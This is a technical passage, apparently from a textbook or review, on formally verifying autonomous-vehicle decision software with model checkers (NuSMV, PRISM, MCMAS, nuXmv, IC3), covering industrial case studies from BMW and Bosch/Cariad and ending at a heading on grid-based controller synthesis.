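The environment model assumes that the obstacle is at least a stopping distance away at the start of every cycle. This assumption is meant to exclude obstacles that appear from nowhere, but in this example it also prevents the obstacle from staying where it is, so the obstacle has to jump forward to make room for the vehicle. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion, accepted the proof that the faulty controller was safe.

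To prevent this, Selvaraj and colleagues also require a proof that the obstacle can stay where it is in every state that satisfies the invariant. The original invariant, "the vehicle has not passed the obstacle", does not meet this condition, but a stronger one, "the vehicle can still stop before the obstacle", does. The faulty controller violates the stronger invariant, so the proof fails, as it should. A corrected controller also reserves the distance it would need to stop after the next cycle, which is 1.67 metres in the example. The prover confirms that this controller is safe.

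Assumptions can also be so strong that the safety controller is unnecessary. In a second model, the ordinary driving software never requests an acceleration that would carry the vehicle further than its braking distance, so the vehicle stays safe whatever the safety controller does. Selvaraj and colleagues detect this by deleting the controller and repeating the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the original proof is not evidence that the controller works.

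We can apply the same test to the braking example. If we assume G(d > 3), the only run left is the one where the vehicle stays in (7,0) forever, and a rule that never brakes also passes.

In the worst case, the assumptions contradict each other. Suppose another engineer adds F(d ≤ 3), because the vehicle should eventually approach the obstacle. No run satisfies both assumptions. The verification task has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the property holds", which is vacuously true on every run where the assumptions fail. A model checker would therefore verify any property, including both that the vehicle never collides and that it collides on every run.

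Engineers can detect a contradiction among the assumptions by having the program search for one run that satisfies them all. Selvaraj and colleagues point out that this does not detect a model in which the controller has nothing to do, because that model still has runs. Engineers therefore need both tests.

### Checking planned manoeuvres against traffic rules

A program can also check a single planned manoeuvre while the vehicle is driving. *From Specifications to Behavior* (Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll, 2019) describes the scene by whether the ego vehicle is in front of (f), behind (b), to the left of (l) or to the right of (r) each other road user, and whether it is on the ordinary road or on a pedestrian crossing. Computer scientists call this a semantic state space, because its states are concepts that people use for traffic instead of coordinates.

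The program first predicts how the surrounding traffic will move over the next four seconds, assuming constant acceleration. At each time step, it divides the free space into regions such as "right of car 1 and behind car 2" and connects neighbouring regions of consecutive steps. Every path through this graph is a manoeuvre. For example, b → r → r → f (behind, right, right, in front) means overtaking on the right. Each path represents a set of trajectories that avoid the predicted positions of the surrounding traffic, although the vehicle may not be physically able to drive all of them.

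Esterle and colleagues then translated three rules from the Vienna Convention into LTL. The ban on overtaking on the right reads

¬congested → G ¬(b ∧ X (b U (r U f)))

The first rule forbids the ego vehicle from starting behind a car, moving to its right and then getting in front of it, however long each phase takes. This rule does not apply in congested traffic, which another part of the software has to detect. The second rule forbids overtaking on the left if the ego vehicle would end up on a pedestrian crossing in front of the other car. The third forbids driving over a crossing in front of a pedestrian.

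NuSMV checked each manoeuvre separately. The last column below multiplies the number of manoeuvres by the time for one:

| Scene | Time step | Manoeuvres | Legal | Time for one | Time for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, two other cars | 1 s | 16 | 16 | 0.044 s | 0.7 s |
| Two lanes, two other cars | 0.5 s | 672 | 640 | 0.045 s | 30 s |
| Two lanes with a crossing, one other road user | 1 s | 139 | 83 | 0.022 s | 3 s |
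| Two lanes with a crossing, one other road user | 0.5 s | 75,441 | 35,531 | 0.024 s | 30 min |
| Three-lane motorway, two other cars | 1 s | 76 | 61 | 0.043 s | 3 s |
| Three-lane motorway, two other cars | 0.5 s | 4,240 | 1,840 | 0.046 s | 3 min |

Half an hour is far too long for a four-second plan. Many of the manoeuvres differ only in when the vehicle changes lane, and a planner could rank the manoeuvres and check only the best few. Most of the time for one manoeuvre probably goes into writing a file and starting NuSMV, since checking ten rules took hardly longer than checking three.

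The method can miss a violation that is spread over several plans. For example, the vehicle may first plan only a move to the right-hand lane, which is legal. In the next plan, it starts to the right of the other car and passes it, which is also legal because the forbidden sequence has to start behind the car. Esterle and colleagues suggest including past states in the check.

Their scene description also has no distances, so "to the right" could mean alongside or 30 metres behind. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026) presents a logic that combines statements about space and time, which could make such rules more precise.

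The result means that the vehicle is not planning to break one of these rules, provided that everyone else moves as predicted. This is much weaker than a proof that covers every choice the others could make. *Simulation and Model Checking for Close to Realtime Overtaking Planning* (2021), which used the model checker SPIN to plan overtaking in simulation, has the same limitation. It leaves uncertainty about other cars' movements to future work and reports failures when the sensor data are wrong.

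Researchers have since formalised many more rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, refers to temporal-logic versions of motorway and intersection rules. Exceptions such as "except in congested traffic" are particularly hard to formalise. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes work on logics in which one rule can override another, and TR2MTL, a system that uses large language models to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. Someone has to check each translation, because a vehicle can satisfy a mistranslated formula and still break the law.

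### The chance of a crash

A model with free choice treats a driver who brakes for no reason like one who keeps going. A probabilistic model gives each step a probability, and the program calculates how likely a crash is. The simplest version is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next step depend only on the current state. If P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, the probability p(s) of ever reaching a crash from s satisfies

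p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. For a crash state, p is 1, and for a state from which no crash is possible, it is 0.

Suppose a vehicle on a motorway is in one of two states, with a normal gap (N) or with a short gap because someone has cut in (T). The numbers are invented and far too pessimistic:

- From N, the vehicle stays in N with probability 0.8, moves to T with 0.1, and leaves the motorway safely with 0.1.
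- From T, it returns to N with probability 0.9, stays in T with 0.05, and crashes with 0.05.

This gives two equations:

p(N) = 0.8 p(N) + 0.1 p(T)
p(T) = 0.9 p(N) + 0.05 p(T) + 0.05

The solution is p(N) = 0.05 and p(T) = 0.1. A program can also approach it by starting with 1 for the crash and 0 for everything else, then applying the recurrence repeatedly. The values for N and T are 0 and 0.05 after one round, 0.005 and 0.0525 after two, and 0.00925 and 0.0571 after three. After k rounds, the values are the probabilities of a crash within k steps, so the same calculation can also be used for questions with a deadline.

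PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, can store the table of transition probabilities as an MTBDD over the bits of the current and the next state. Here the table has 16 entries, counting the crash and the safe exit as states, but only six different values. To apply the recurrence, PRISM multiplies the diagram for P by the diagram for p. It then eliminates the next-state variables by adding f₀ and f₁, where an ordinary BDD program would combine them with *or*. The diagram for P can stay small if the same probabilities occur in many places, but the diagram for p may become large because almost every state can have a different crash probability.

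If some choices remain open, the model is a Markov decision process. In each state, the program then uses either the choice with the highest p, which gives the worst case, or the choice with the lowest p, which gives the best decision for the ego vehicle.

Two studies apply this approach to vehicles. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) uses a Markov chain whose states are the situations a vehicle can be in, plus its failures. Calculating the probability of failure from each situation shows which situations are the most dangerous. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) assigns probabilities to errors in the vehicle's perception. For each true state, its PRISM model contains a probability distribution over what the perception system reports in a given scenario. The controller acts on the reported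 state while the vehicle moves according to the true one, so the model can include accidents caused by applying a correct rule to a wrong input.

A probability is more informative to passengers than a yes or no, but it depends on numbers that are hard to measure. If other drivers in the example cut in twice as often, so that the vehicle moves from N to T with probability 0.2 and stays in N with probability 0.7, the crash probability from N rises from 5% to 9.5%. The result is more reliable for comparing two manoeuvres in the same model than for estimating the actual risk of a journey.

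### What the vehicle knows

A lane change into a free lane is safe, but if the vehicle could not see the lane, it was safe only by luck. MCMAS, a model checker for systems of several agents, can express this difference. Each agent has variables that it can observe. An agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every reachable state that looks the same to that agent. For the ego vehicle, the states in which it knows φ are

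K φ = R ∧ ¬∃x′: (E(x, x′) ∧ R(x′) ∧ ¬φ(x′))

Here R is the set of reachable states, and E is true if the ego vehicle's observations are the same in both states. Since R, E and φ are Boolean functions, MCMAS can calculate this with BDDs, much as a symbolic model checker calculates predecessors.

Suppose the sensor reports "free" both when the lane is free and when a motorcycle is in the blind spot, and both states are reachable. The ego vehicle then never knows that the lane is free, even when it is. The property

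G (change → K free)

fails, although a model without the motorcycle would satisfy it. For a passenger, this property means that the vehicle changes lane only when its observations rule out an occupied lane, as far as the model describes the sensors correctly.

MCMAS can also check whether an agent has a strategy, a way of acting that achieves a goal whatever the other agents do. Engineers could use this to tell crashes that a better rule would have prevented from unavoidable ones.

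Information from other vehicles can improve what a vehicle knows. In *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025) consider several vehicles at a junction that exchange yes/no beliefs, such as "a pedestrian has been detected". They rank the vehicles by the quality of their view, and a BDD tests the beliefs in that order. A vehicle changes its own belief if all the better-placed vehicles it consults disagree with it.

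However, the formula that Saidi and colleagues give for this rule only changes a belief from true to false, although their description also covers changes from false to true. If the formula is taken literally, a vehicle that has seen a pedestrian would give up its belief if the others disagreed, while a vehicle that had missed the pedestrian would never correct its mistake. Checking the three-input case with a BDD would reveal this asymmetry. The method is intended to reduce perception errors and does not prove that the vehicles avoid a crash.

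### A prototype in a car park

A group centred at the University of Sheffield applied both MCMAS and PRISM to a road vehicle. In *Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues (2021) developed the decision layer for a vehicle that looks for a parking space among pedestrians and other cars. Al-Nuaimi's doctoral thesis, *Verification-Driven Design, Simulation and Implementation of a Self-Driving Vehicle* (2020), describes how the system ran in simulation and on an electric prototype built with Tata Motors.

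The vehicle normally drives at 5 mph. If something moves within 6 metres ahead or 2 metres on any other side, the vehicle slows to 2 mph. If the object comes within 3 metres ahead or 1 metre on any other side, the vehicle stops. It also stops for fast-moving objects in the outer zone.

Al-Nuaimi and colleagues used MCMAS during development to check the rules for consistency and stability. The rules are consistent if they never set a variable to both true and false, written in CTL as AG ¬(EX b ∧ EX ¬b) for each variable b. They are stable if applying them repeatedly always leads to a state that no longer changes. The model had 1,052,670 reachable states, and MCMAS checked it in 0.038 seconds using at most 16,352 diagram nodes. The number of states is close to 2²⁰, so the model probably contains about 20 yes/no inputs that vary almost independently, which BDDs handle easily.

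This result means the vehicle will not receive contradictory instructions, but it does not show that the instructions prevent a crash. The two properties do not involve knowledge or strategies, so a checker that cannot reason about these, such as NuSMV, could probably have checked them too.

PRISM was used to estimate the risk of the current motion plan while the vehicle was driving. In the published example, a pedestrian and a car are approaching. The pedestrian continues straight on with probability 0.6, changes lane with probability 0.3 and stops with probability 0.1. The car's driver slows down with probability 0.6, keeps the same speed with probability 0.3 and stops with probability 0.1.

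| Road user | States | Transitions | Time | Highest collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1,238 | 3,884 | 0.036 s | 0.252 |
| Car | 659 | 2,230 | 0.019 s | 0.003 |

The one-in-four chance of hitting a pedestrian applies to one motion plan, which the decision layer can reject in favour of a safer one. The stopping rule is a separate safeguard. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues took some of the behaviour from recordings and a public dataset, but warn that the probabilities may not reflect how people behave.

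The decision layer runs every 100 milliseconds. Checking one plan against both road users takes 55 milliseconds, so if the checks run one after another, there is no time to check a second plan in the same cycle.

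## Industrial models too large for decision diagrams

NuSMV checked the drone's decision rule in under a second, but a carmaker's model can be too large for it. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner, 2020) describes a BMW project in which some NuSMV checks ran out of memory and the engineers stopped others after several hours. They finished the work by replacing decision diagrams with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a Boolean formula true. Bosch and Cariad, the Volkswagen Group's software company, also used solvers to check the lane-change planner of a motorway pilot.

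### Small results, large intermediate steps

The diagram for all reachable states may be tiny, but a model checker first has to build diagrams for intermediate sets of states, and any of these can be too large. Suppose a vehicle is approaching a toll plaza with ten lanes. For each lane i, oᵢ is true if the lane is occupied, and mᵢ is the value of oᵢ that the vehicle last stored. At the start, all lanes are free and all stored values are false. In every step, the occupancy can change arbitrarily, and the vehicle either stores all the new values or keeps all the old ones.

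After one step, the stored values either match the lanes or are still all "free". After two steps, every combination is possible. The table shows the number of decision nodes for two variable orders:

| Round | Reachable states so far | All o, then all m | Pairs (o₁, m₁, o₂, m₂ and so on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the starting state | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | stored values match the lanes or are all "free" | 4,072 | 63 |
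| 2 | every combination | 0 | 0 |

For twenty lanes, the diagram in round 1 has about 4.2 million nodes with the first order and 133 with the second. A program with too little memory for the larger diagram would fail one round before it shrank to a single end point.

Calculating successors can need even more memory than storing the sets, because the combination of the current set with the step relation T depends on both the current-state and the next-state variables. The diagram for this combination can be much larger than the diagram for the successors.

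### Ways to save memory

A program can change the variable order during a computation. In the toll plaza example, this could save almost all the memory. But reordering takes time, and some functions, such as multiplication, have no good order.

Splitting the step relation into a list of smaller diagrams, as NuSMV does, avoids building T as a whole and lets the program remove some variables early. It does not shrink the reachable sets, so round 1 would still need 4,072 nodes with the first order.

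Engineers can also drop variables that cannot affect the property. Starting from the variables in the property, the program adds every variable that influences their next values, and repeats this until it finds no more. The resulting set is the cone of influence. If the braking model had a variable for the indicator light, the program could drop it, because neither the gap nor the closing speed depends on it. The method removes no variables if all parts of a system influence one another.

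More hardware can also help. The two halves of an "apply" step are independent, so parallel packages can run them on different processor cores, which saves time but not memory. Sølvsten and van de Pol's program (2025) stores diagrams on disk, so it can handle ones too large for main memory.

*XBDD* (Gan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the diagrams themselves smaller. Many packages already store a function and its negation as one graph and mark an arrow if the final answer has to be reversed. *XBDD* extends this idea to the inputs. Each arrow also carries a list of variables whose values the program has to reverse, so a ∧ b and ¬a ∧ b can share their nodes. For example, if the order puts the lanes first, an ordinary diagram for the condition "the stored values match the lanes" needs 3,069 decision nodes for ten lanes, because it has a separate test for each of the 1,024 possible occupancies.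 These tests differ only in which inputs they reverse, so 20 nodes are enough with the new arrows.

On a set of circuit benchmarks, the new diagrams had up to 93% fewer nodes than those of CUDD, a mature and widely used package, and used up to 61% less memory. Building them took anywhere from 24% less time to 41% more. The gain for a traffic model would depend on how many of its parts are mirror images of each other in this sense.

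### Bounded model checking

A SAT solver can use far less memory than a decision diagram because it looks for one solution, whereas the diagram represents all of them. The solver guesses the value of a variable, works out which other values follow, and repeats this until it finds a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it determines which guesses caused it, records a condition that rules out that combination, and tries again. If the recorded conditions rule out every combination of values, the formula has no solution.

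Bounded model checking expresses the question "can the vehicle crash within k steps?" as one formula. The program makes a separate copy of all the variables for each moment, s₀ to sₖ, and joins the copies with the step relation:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (crash(s₀) ∨ … ∨ crash(sₖ))

Here I describes the starting states. Any solution is a complete crash sequence, and if there is no solution, no crash is possible within k steps.

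For the braking rule with a threshold of 2, a state takes five bits, so the formula for k = 4 has 25 variables. It has no solution, and an engineer who stopped there might believe the rule was safe. For k = 5 the formula has 30 variables, and the solver finds the crash, in which the vehicle starts to brake only in (1,2).

Engineers therefore usually raise k until they find a violation or run out of time. Each step adds one copy of the model to the formula, but the solving time can grow much faster. For liveness properties, the formula also requires the last state to equal an earlier one, because a counterexample must contain a loop.

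A bounded check becomes a full proof if k is at least the number of steps needed to reach every reachable state. For the safe braking rule with a threshold of 3, this number is 5, because no new states appear after the fifth step. The number is usually very hard to calculate for a large model.

### Proofs without a bound

k-induction removes the bound by adding a second question. The first is still a bounded check, which asks whether the vehicle can crash in any of its first k states. The second ignores the starting state and asks whether k safe states in a row, anywhere in the model, can lead to a crash in the next step. If the answer to both is no, the vehicle never crashes, because the first crash would have to follow k safe states.

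For the braking rule with a threshold of 3, k = 1 is not enough. The solver finds the step from (1,2) to (0,1), which starts in a safe state and ends in a crash. The vehicle never enters (1,2), but the second question also covers unreachable states. With k = 2, the solver would need a state that leads to (1,2), and the backward search showed that there is none. Two short formulas are therefore enough to prove that the rule is safe for runs of any length.

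Unreachable states can also make the method fail. Suppose the model has a variable for a brake defect, which is false at the start and never changes, and a vehicle with the defect cannot slow down. A defective vehicle could wait in (7,0) for any number of steps and then drive into the obstacle. The answer to the second question is therefore yes for every k, although the defect never occurs from the model's starting state. A program can prevent this by also requiring all the states in the row to be different. The longest crash sequence without a repeated state then has seven safe states, so the proof succeeds with k = 8. In an industrial model, such a sequence might have millions of states.

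IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, deals with unreachable states by learning to exclude them. It is also known as property-directed reachability (PDR). The solver only ever has to consider one step at a time. For the braking rule with a threshold of 3, the proof goes like this:

1. The solver looks for a safe state from which the next step is a crash, and finds (1,2).
2. It checks whether the vehicle can start in (1,2) or enter it from another state. Neither is possible, so the program may exclude it.
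3. Before doing so, the program tries to exclude more states at once, by leaving out parts of the description of (1,2) for as long as the check in step 2 still succeeds. It leaves out the last bit of the gap, and thereby excludes every state with a gap of at most 1 and a closing speed of 2.
4. The solver repeats the search from step 1 and finds nothing.

The program has now found that the gap is always above 0, and above 1 whenever the closing speed is 2. This invariant allows 20 states, 7 more than the vehicle can reach, but it is short and can be checked in one step.

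If another state leads to (1,2), the program examines that state in the same way. With a threshold of 2, the search gets back to the starting state, and the chain of states it followed shows how the crash happens. IC3 keeps one condition for the states reachable within one step, another for those reachable within two steps, and so on. The proof is complete when two neighbouring conditions become equal.

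IC3 also handles the brake defect well. When it examines a defective vehicle that is about to crash, it can leave out the gap and the speed and keep only the defect, because no step turns the defect from false to true. One condition then excludes all defective vehicles.

### Numbers instead of bits

SAT solvers work on bits, so engineers still have to divide distances and speeds into steps. SMT solvers accept conditions on the numbers themselves. In a typical SMT solver, a SAT solver chooses which conditions should be true, and an arithmetic procedure tests whether any numbers satisfy them all.

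Suppose the gap in the braking model can be any real number. The SAT solver might try a step in which the gap is above 3, the new closing speed is at most 2 and the new gap is 0 or less. The new gap is the old gap minus the new speed, so it must be above 1. The arithmetic procedure therefore finds the three conditions incompatible, and the SAT solver does not combine them again, which rules out infinitely many gaps at once.

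This works best for linear arithmetic, in which a program may add variables and multiply them by constants. A model with steps of fixed length can often describe motion in this way. Braking is harder. In the braking model, a vehicle that slows down by 1 in each step still covers (c − 1) + (c − 2) + … cells before it stops, so the vehicle can avoid the obstacle only if

d > c(c − 1)/2

The square of the speed makes the condition non-linear. For speeds of up to 2, two simple conditions can replace it, but a wider range of speeds needs more of them.

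k-induction and IC3 can both use an SMT solver instead of a SAT solver. But with real numbers, a model can have infinitely many states, and the program may go on adding conditions without ever reaching a proof or a crash.

### BMW: which computers drive the car

The BMW project concerned the software that decides which of the car's computers are in charge, not the choice of manoeuvres. In conditional automation, the driver does not have to watch the road, so the car must be able to drive on for a while after a component fails. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2020) describes a car with two channels, a main one and a backup, each with its own sensors, computers, brakes and steering. A switching logic, called the arbitration logic, chooses between normal operation and three backup modes. After a failure, it has 200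 milliseconds to activate a mode that works.

The logic consists of seven small programs on different control units. Each program is in a state such as initialising, ready, active or passive, and its next state depends on the states of the others. Fritzsch and colleagues modelled this in NuSMV with about 1,500 lines of code, 69 state variables and 38 LTL constraints. Each step of the model represents a 10-millisecond processing cycle. If a signal goes missing, the receiver uses the last value for three cycles and then treats the connection as failed.

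The model includes 42 types of failure, which affect control units, connections and power supplies. BMW's requirements specify the correct mode for every single failure and for every pair, and the order of the two failures can matter. The engineers ran each case separately:

42 + 42 × 42 = 1,806 runs

This counts 42 pairs in which a failure is combined with itself, so slightly fewer runs would have been enough.

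Checking with decision diagrams failed for some of these cases even though each run covered at most two failures. Reducing the model to the cone of influence didn't help, probably because the control units all depend on one another. Other changes helped. Several formulas were very slow to check because they used the operator "at some time in the past", so the engineers replaced each use with an ordinary variable that becomes true when the event happens and stays true. They also wrote a program that runs many copies of NuSMV at once, one per constraint, because NuSMV uses only one processor core.

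Bounded model checking then made the project feasible. With a bound of 70 steps, most constraints took 3 to 10 minutes and none took more than 15. All 1,806 runs took about 30 hours on 40 cores. The formula for one check contains 71 copies of the 69 variables, or 4,899 variables in all, yet no NuSMV process used more than about 800 MB of memory.

Schmid and colleagues report on the same project but count 48 failures and 2,256 pairs. Checking the pairs took seven days on an ordinary four-core computer.

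### What 0.7 seconds can prove

Seventy steps of 10 milliseconds cover 0.7 seconds. The system needs 15 steps to start and has 20 to react to a failure, so 70 steps are enough for a start, two failures and both reactions. Within this period, the result covers every failure timing the model allows, which no test programme could do.

The result does not directly cover a failure after ten minutes of driving. The engineers argue that the system is stable once it has started up. If so, the logic is in the same state after ten minutes as after 0.2 seconds, and the result applies to failures at both times. Proving this requires showing that all variables, including timers, stop changing after startup and again between the first failure and the second. Schmid and colleagues check that the correct mode stays active for a short period around the deadline. This is weaker, because a timer could still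 be running while the mode stays the same.

The check would miss some faults in any case. A counter might overflow after a minute, or a loose connection might fail and recover repeatedly, whereas the model allows each failure only once per run. If the driver does not take over, the car brakes by itself, but this would normally begin long after the first 0.7 seconds. Fritzsch and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may make the results unsound and suggest a higher one. Using k-induction or IC3 might have removed the bound, at least for rules that require that something never happen.

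The model also simplifies timing. All seven programs advance at the same instant, whereas the real control units exchange messages over several networks and do not run in step. The engineers tried an older NuSMV option that lets each program run at its own pace, but it also let programs pause for any length of time, which produced many false alarms. Schmid and colleagues argue that the model partly imitates irregular timing because failures can occur at any moment, but this does not cover messages that arrive in an unusual order when nothing has failed.

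The project found one fault. If a communication network recovered from a failure at a particular moment, two operating modes could be active at once, and the logic would produce contradictory results about which computers control the car. Schmid and colleagues call this a theoretical failure and regard the otherwise clean result as a sign that the system, already in road tests, was mature. The usual industry method, in which engineers list possible failures and their effects, would probably have missed a fault that depends on such exact timing.

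### Bosch and Cariad: a real lane-change planner

A 2024 study by König and colleagues comes much closer to verifying the decision layer of a car. They worked on the planner for a motorway pilot while other engineers were still developing it, and selected the part that decides whether to move into the faster lane. This part has more than 1,000 lines of C++.

A program translates the C++ code into an intermediate language, and a second tool, Kratos2, translates that into the input language of the model checker nuXmv, so nobody had to rewrite the code by hand as a model. Short comments in the C++ code link its variables to quantities in the traffic model, such as the ego vehicle's speed. Developers need to change these comments only when the planner starts using a new input. nuXmv checks the combined model with SAT and SMT methods.

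The traffic model has three straight lanes and steps of one second. In each step, every other car may change its speed by −8 to +6 metres per second. It may also change lanes by indicating and then moving across, and may abort at either stage. The other cars may only make moves that leave the ego vehicle able to avoid a collision by staying in its lane and immediately braking at 8 m/s². The model assumes that sensors and brakes work perfectly. The property to verify is that the ego vehicle never collides with a car in front of it.

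nuXmv found two ways to crash. In the first, a car directly ahead hides a second one from the planner:

1. The ego vehicle has just braked from 25 to 9 m/s behind car A. Car B is further ahead in the same lane and is braking hard.
2. Car A starts to move to the middle lane and accelerates. Part of it is still in the ego vehicle's lane, so the planner treats it as the car to follow.
3. Because car A is pulling away, the ego vehicle accelerates to 11 m/s. Car B stops, and the ego vehicle hits it.

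The planner considers only the nearest car ahead in each lane. Considering two or three would not remove the fault, because a longer row of cars can hide a stationary one in the same way. König and colleagues conclude that the ego vehicle must keep enough distance to stop in time even in the worst case.

In the second crash, two cars merge into the same space. The ego vehicle decides to move to the free middle lane and indicates for two steps before moving. The planner checks only the adjacent lane, so it ignores a car in the far lane that is also moving to the middle. The toy overtaking vehicle had a similar fault when its lane change took two steps. The planner could avoid the crash by also considering cars between the middle and far lanes, or by cancelling the lane change more readily. The other driver could arguably have avoided it too, but the ego vehicle is at least partly to blame.

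The researchers replayed both crashes in a simulator with the complete driving software, and the planner made the same mistakes, so these were not artifacts of the translation or the simple traffic model. König and colleagues say that ordinary tests would also have found the faults, but with considerably more effort.

### Run times and what they measure

The engineers agreed that a check on every code change should take about two minutes, a nightly check about four hours, and a check before a release five days or more. The table shows the average times for the real planner. It includes only runs that finished:

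| Other cars | Bounded: runs | Bounded: average | Unbounded: runs | Unbounded: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 50 | about 1 min | 6 | 30 s |
| 2 | over 30 | about 1 min | over 50 | 1 to 7 h |
| 3 | about 10 | about 2 min | 2 | 16.6 h |
| 4 | about 10 | about 2 min | 1 | 5.7 days |
| 5 | about 10 | about 5 min | none | – |
| 10 | 2 | 19.6 min | none | – |

Bounded checks are fast enough for everyday development. The unbounded times are harder to interpret because the planner still contained its faults, so every completed run found a crash instead of proving the planner safe. The times therefore measure how long the unbounded methods took to find a crash that the bounded method finds in minutes. A proof for a corrected planner might take more or less time. The averages also leave out many unbounded runs with three or four other cars that ran for days or weeks without finishing.

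König and colleagues did obtain proofs for a much simpler planner of about 100 lines, which they wrote for publication because the real code is confidential. It reproduces both faults, and after they repaired it, nuXmv proved that it causes no crash in the traffic model. They also proved that the traffic model works as intended, for example that other cars never force the ego vehicle into a collision. They do not report a proof for the real planner.

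The growth in run time with the number of cars may matter less than it seems. In all their runs, adding more than two other cars revealed no new faults, and the highest estimates of how many are needed on a straight three-lane motorway are four or five. Unpredictable run times are a bigger problem in practice. A small change to the planner or the traffic model can double or triple the run time, and nobody can tell whether a run will take a minute or two weeks. If the planner is correct, a bounded search can keep raising the bound for ever.

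nuXmv also keeps returning essentially the same crash until someone repairs the fault. The researchers obtained two different crashes from one version of the planner only because they prohibited the ego vehicle from changing lane in one of the runs. A development team that cannot repair the first fault immediately may therefore not find out about the second.

A one-second time step was short enough to find these faults, but König and colleagues leave open whether it is short enough for a proof. At a closing speed of 25 m/s, the ego vehicle gains 25 metres on the car ahead in each step. It could be behind that car at one step and past it at the next, so a model that only compares positions once a second needs an extra condition to detect the crash.

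### Work since 2024

In the lecture slides *Verification and Validation (V&V) of Autonomous Robots*, Klauck (2025), one of the Bosch researchers, attributes the project's success to translating the production code automatically and integrating the checks into the developers' usual tools. Klauck also lists difficulties in this project and a second one. Engineers need help writing formal specifications, and someone has to check that the model is valid.

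Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, avoid the long search. Nenchev was at BMW at the time. They check the code of a cruise control that follows the car ahead and of a system that keeps the vehicle in its lane. Before looking at the code, they compute a safe set of states, in each of which some available action always keeps the vehicle inside the set. Bounded model checking then only has to show that the code outputs such an action in every state of the set. One step is enough, because the vehicle is then still in the set and the same argument applies again. This is induction with k = 1, using an invariant computed in advance.

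In the braking model, the safe set contains all states with a gap above 0 except (1,2), from which even braking ends in a crash. With a threshold of 2, the rule allows the step from (3,2) to (1,2), which leaves the set. The check therefore finds the fault by examining a single step, while bounded model checking from the starting state needs k = 5 to find it. However, the check covers every state in the set, so it may reject a controller because of a state that the vehicle never enters.

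The two functions depend on each other, since a vehicle cannot stay in its lane if it takes a bend too fast. Nenchev and colleagues handle this with a contract. The cruise control guarantees that the speed stays below

v ≤ √(gμ/κ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, μ the friction between tyres and road, and κ the curvature of the bend. The lane-keeping system may rely on a speed within agreed limits, and in return it keeps the curvature within its own limits. The researchers can then verify each function separately. They checked seven types of controller, some of which used neural networks, in a matter of minutes. Computing the safe sets may still take exponential time, but they have to do this only once for each vehicle model and not after every code change.

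Like the Bosch and Cariad study, the method assumes perfect perception. It covers car following and lane keeping but not lane changes. For a lane change, the safe set would have to include the positions and speeds of cars in several lanes, and its size would grow with every car.

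## Continuous motion: grids, proofs and reachable sets

In the braking model, the gap and the closing speed are whole numbers that change once per step. A real gap takes every value between 20 metres and 19 as it shrinks. A decision diagram tests a fixed number of bits, so it can distinguish only finitely many states, but a real car has infinitely many.

The decision layer still changes in jumps, from *keep* to *signal* to *change*. A hybrid system combines such jumps with continuous motion. In *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicle Models*, Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues point out that verification is undecidable for hybrid systems with non-linear motion, which means that no program can answer every such question correctly in finite time. A car's motion is non-linear as soon as it steers, because its path depends on the sine and cosine of its heading.

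Engineers can still obtain proofs for particular vehicles. They can divide the state space into cells and round in the safe direction, prove a formula for all speeds and distances at once, or calculate every position other vehicles could occupy over the next few seconds.

### Dividing the state space into cells

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle and can brake at no more than 4 m/s². One cell of the grid contains all states with a gap of 20 to 25 metres and a speed of 10 to 12 m/s. After one second of full braking, the vehicle has slowed to 6 to 8 m/s and covered 8 to 10 metres, so the gap is between 10 and 17 metres. If every cell spans 5 metres of gap, the vehicle is now in the cell for 10 to 15 metres or the one for 15 to 20, and the program records a possible step to both.

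Every real motion therefore has a counterpart on the grid, but the grid also contains motions that no car could make. From the cell for 10 to 15 metres, another second of braking leads to a gap of 4 to 11 metres and a speed of 2 to 4 m/s. Gaps under 5 metres fall in the cell for 0 to 5 metres, so the program must allow for a vehicle half a metre from the obstacle at 4 m/s. That vehicle would need 2 metres to stop, so the program rejects the original cell as unsafe.

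In reality, every vehicle in that cell can stop in time, because it needs at most 12² / (2 × 4) = 18 metres and has at least 20. With cells 1 metre wide, the rounding errors are small enough for the program to confirm this, but the grid has five times as many cells. Gu and colleagues describe the same trade-off for maps, where large cells rule out paths that the vehicle could take and small cells increase computing time.

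### Computing a safe controller

A program can use a grid to construct a controller instead of checking an existing one. The survey *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) describes the resulting guarantee that, within the limits of the model, a vehicle with this controller meets its specification whatever the environment does.

Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues (2018), in *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis*, explain the standard calculation. The program starts with W₀, the set of all cells that lie entirely in the safe region, and removes cells round by round:

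Wₖ₊₁ = the cells in Wₖ from which at least one action leads only to cells in Wₖ

The controller chooses the action, but rounding and disturbances such as wind determine which cell the vehicle enters next. An action is therefore allowed only if all its possible next cells are in the set. When the set stops shrinking, the program stores each remaining cell with all the actions that keep the vehicle inside the set. An empty set can mean that no safe controller exists, or only that the cells are too large.

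The guarantee covers the sampling instants, when the controller reads the state and chooses an action. Hsu and colleagues assume that the time steps and cells are chosen so that the vehicle cannot skip over a cell between two instants.

Tools such as Pessoa and SCOTS can store the controller as a BDD. The diagram tests the bits that encode the cell and the action, and returns yes if the controller allows that action in that cell.

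### How fast the grids grow

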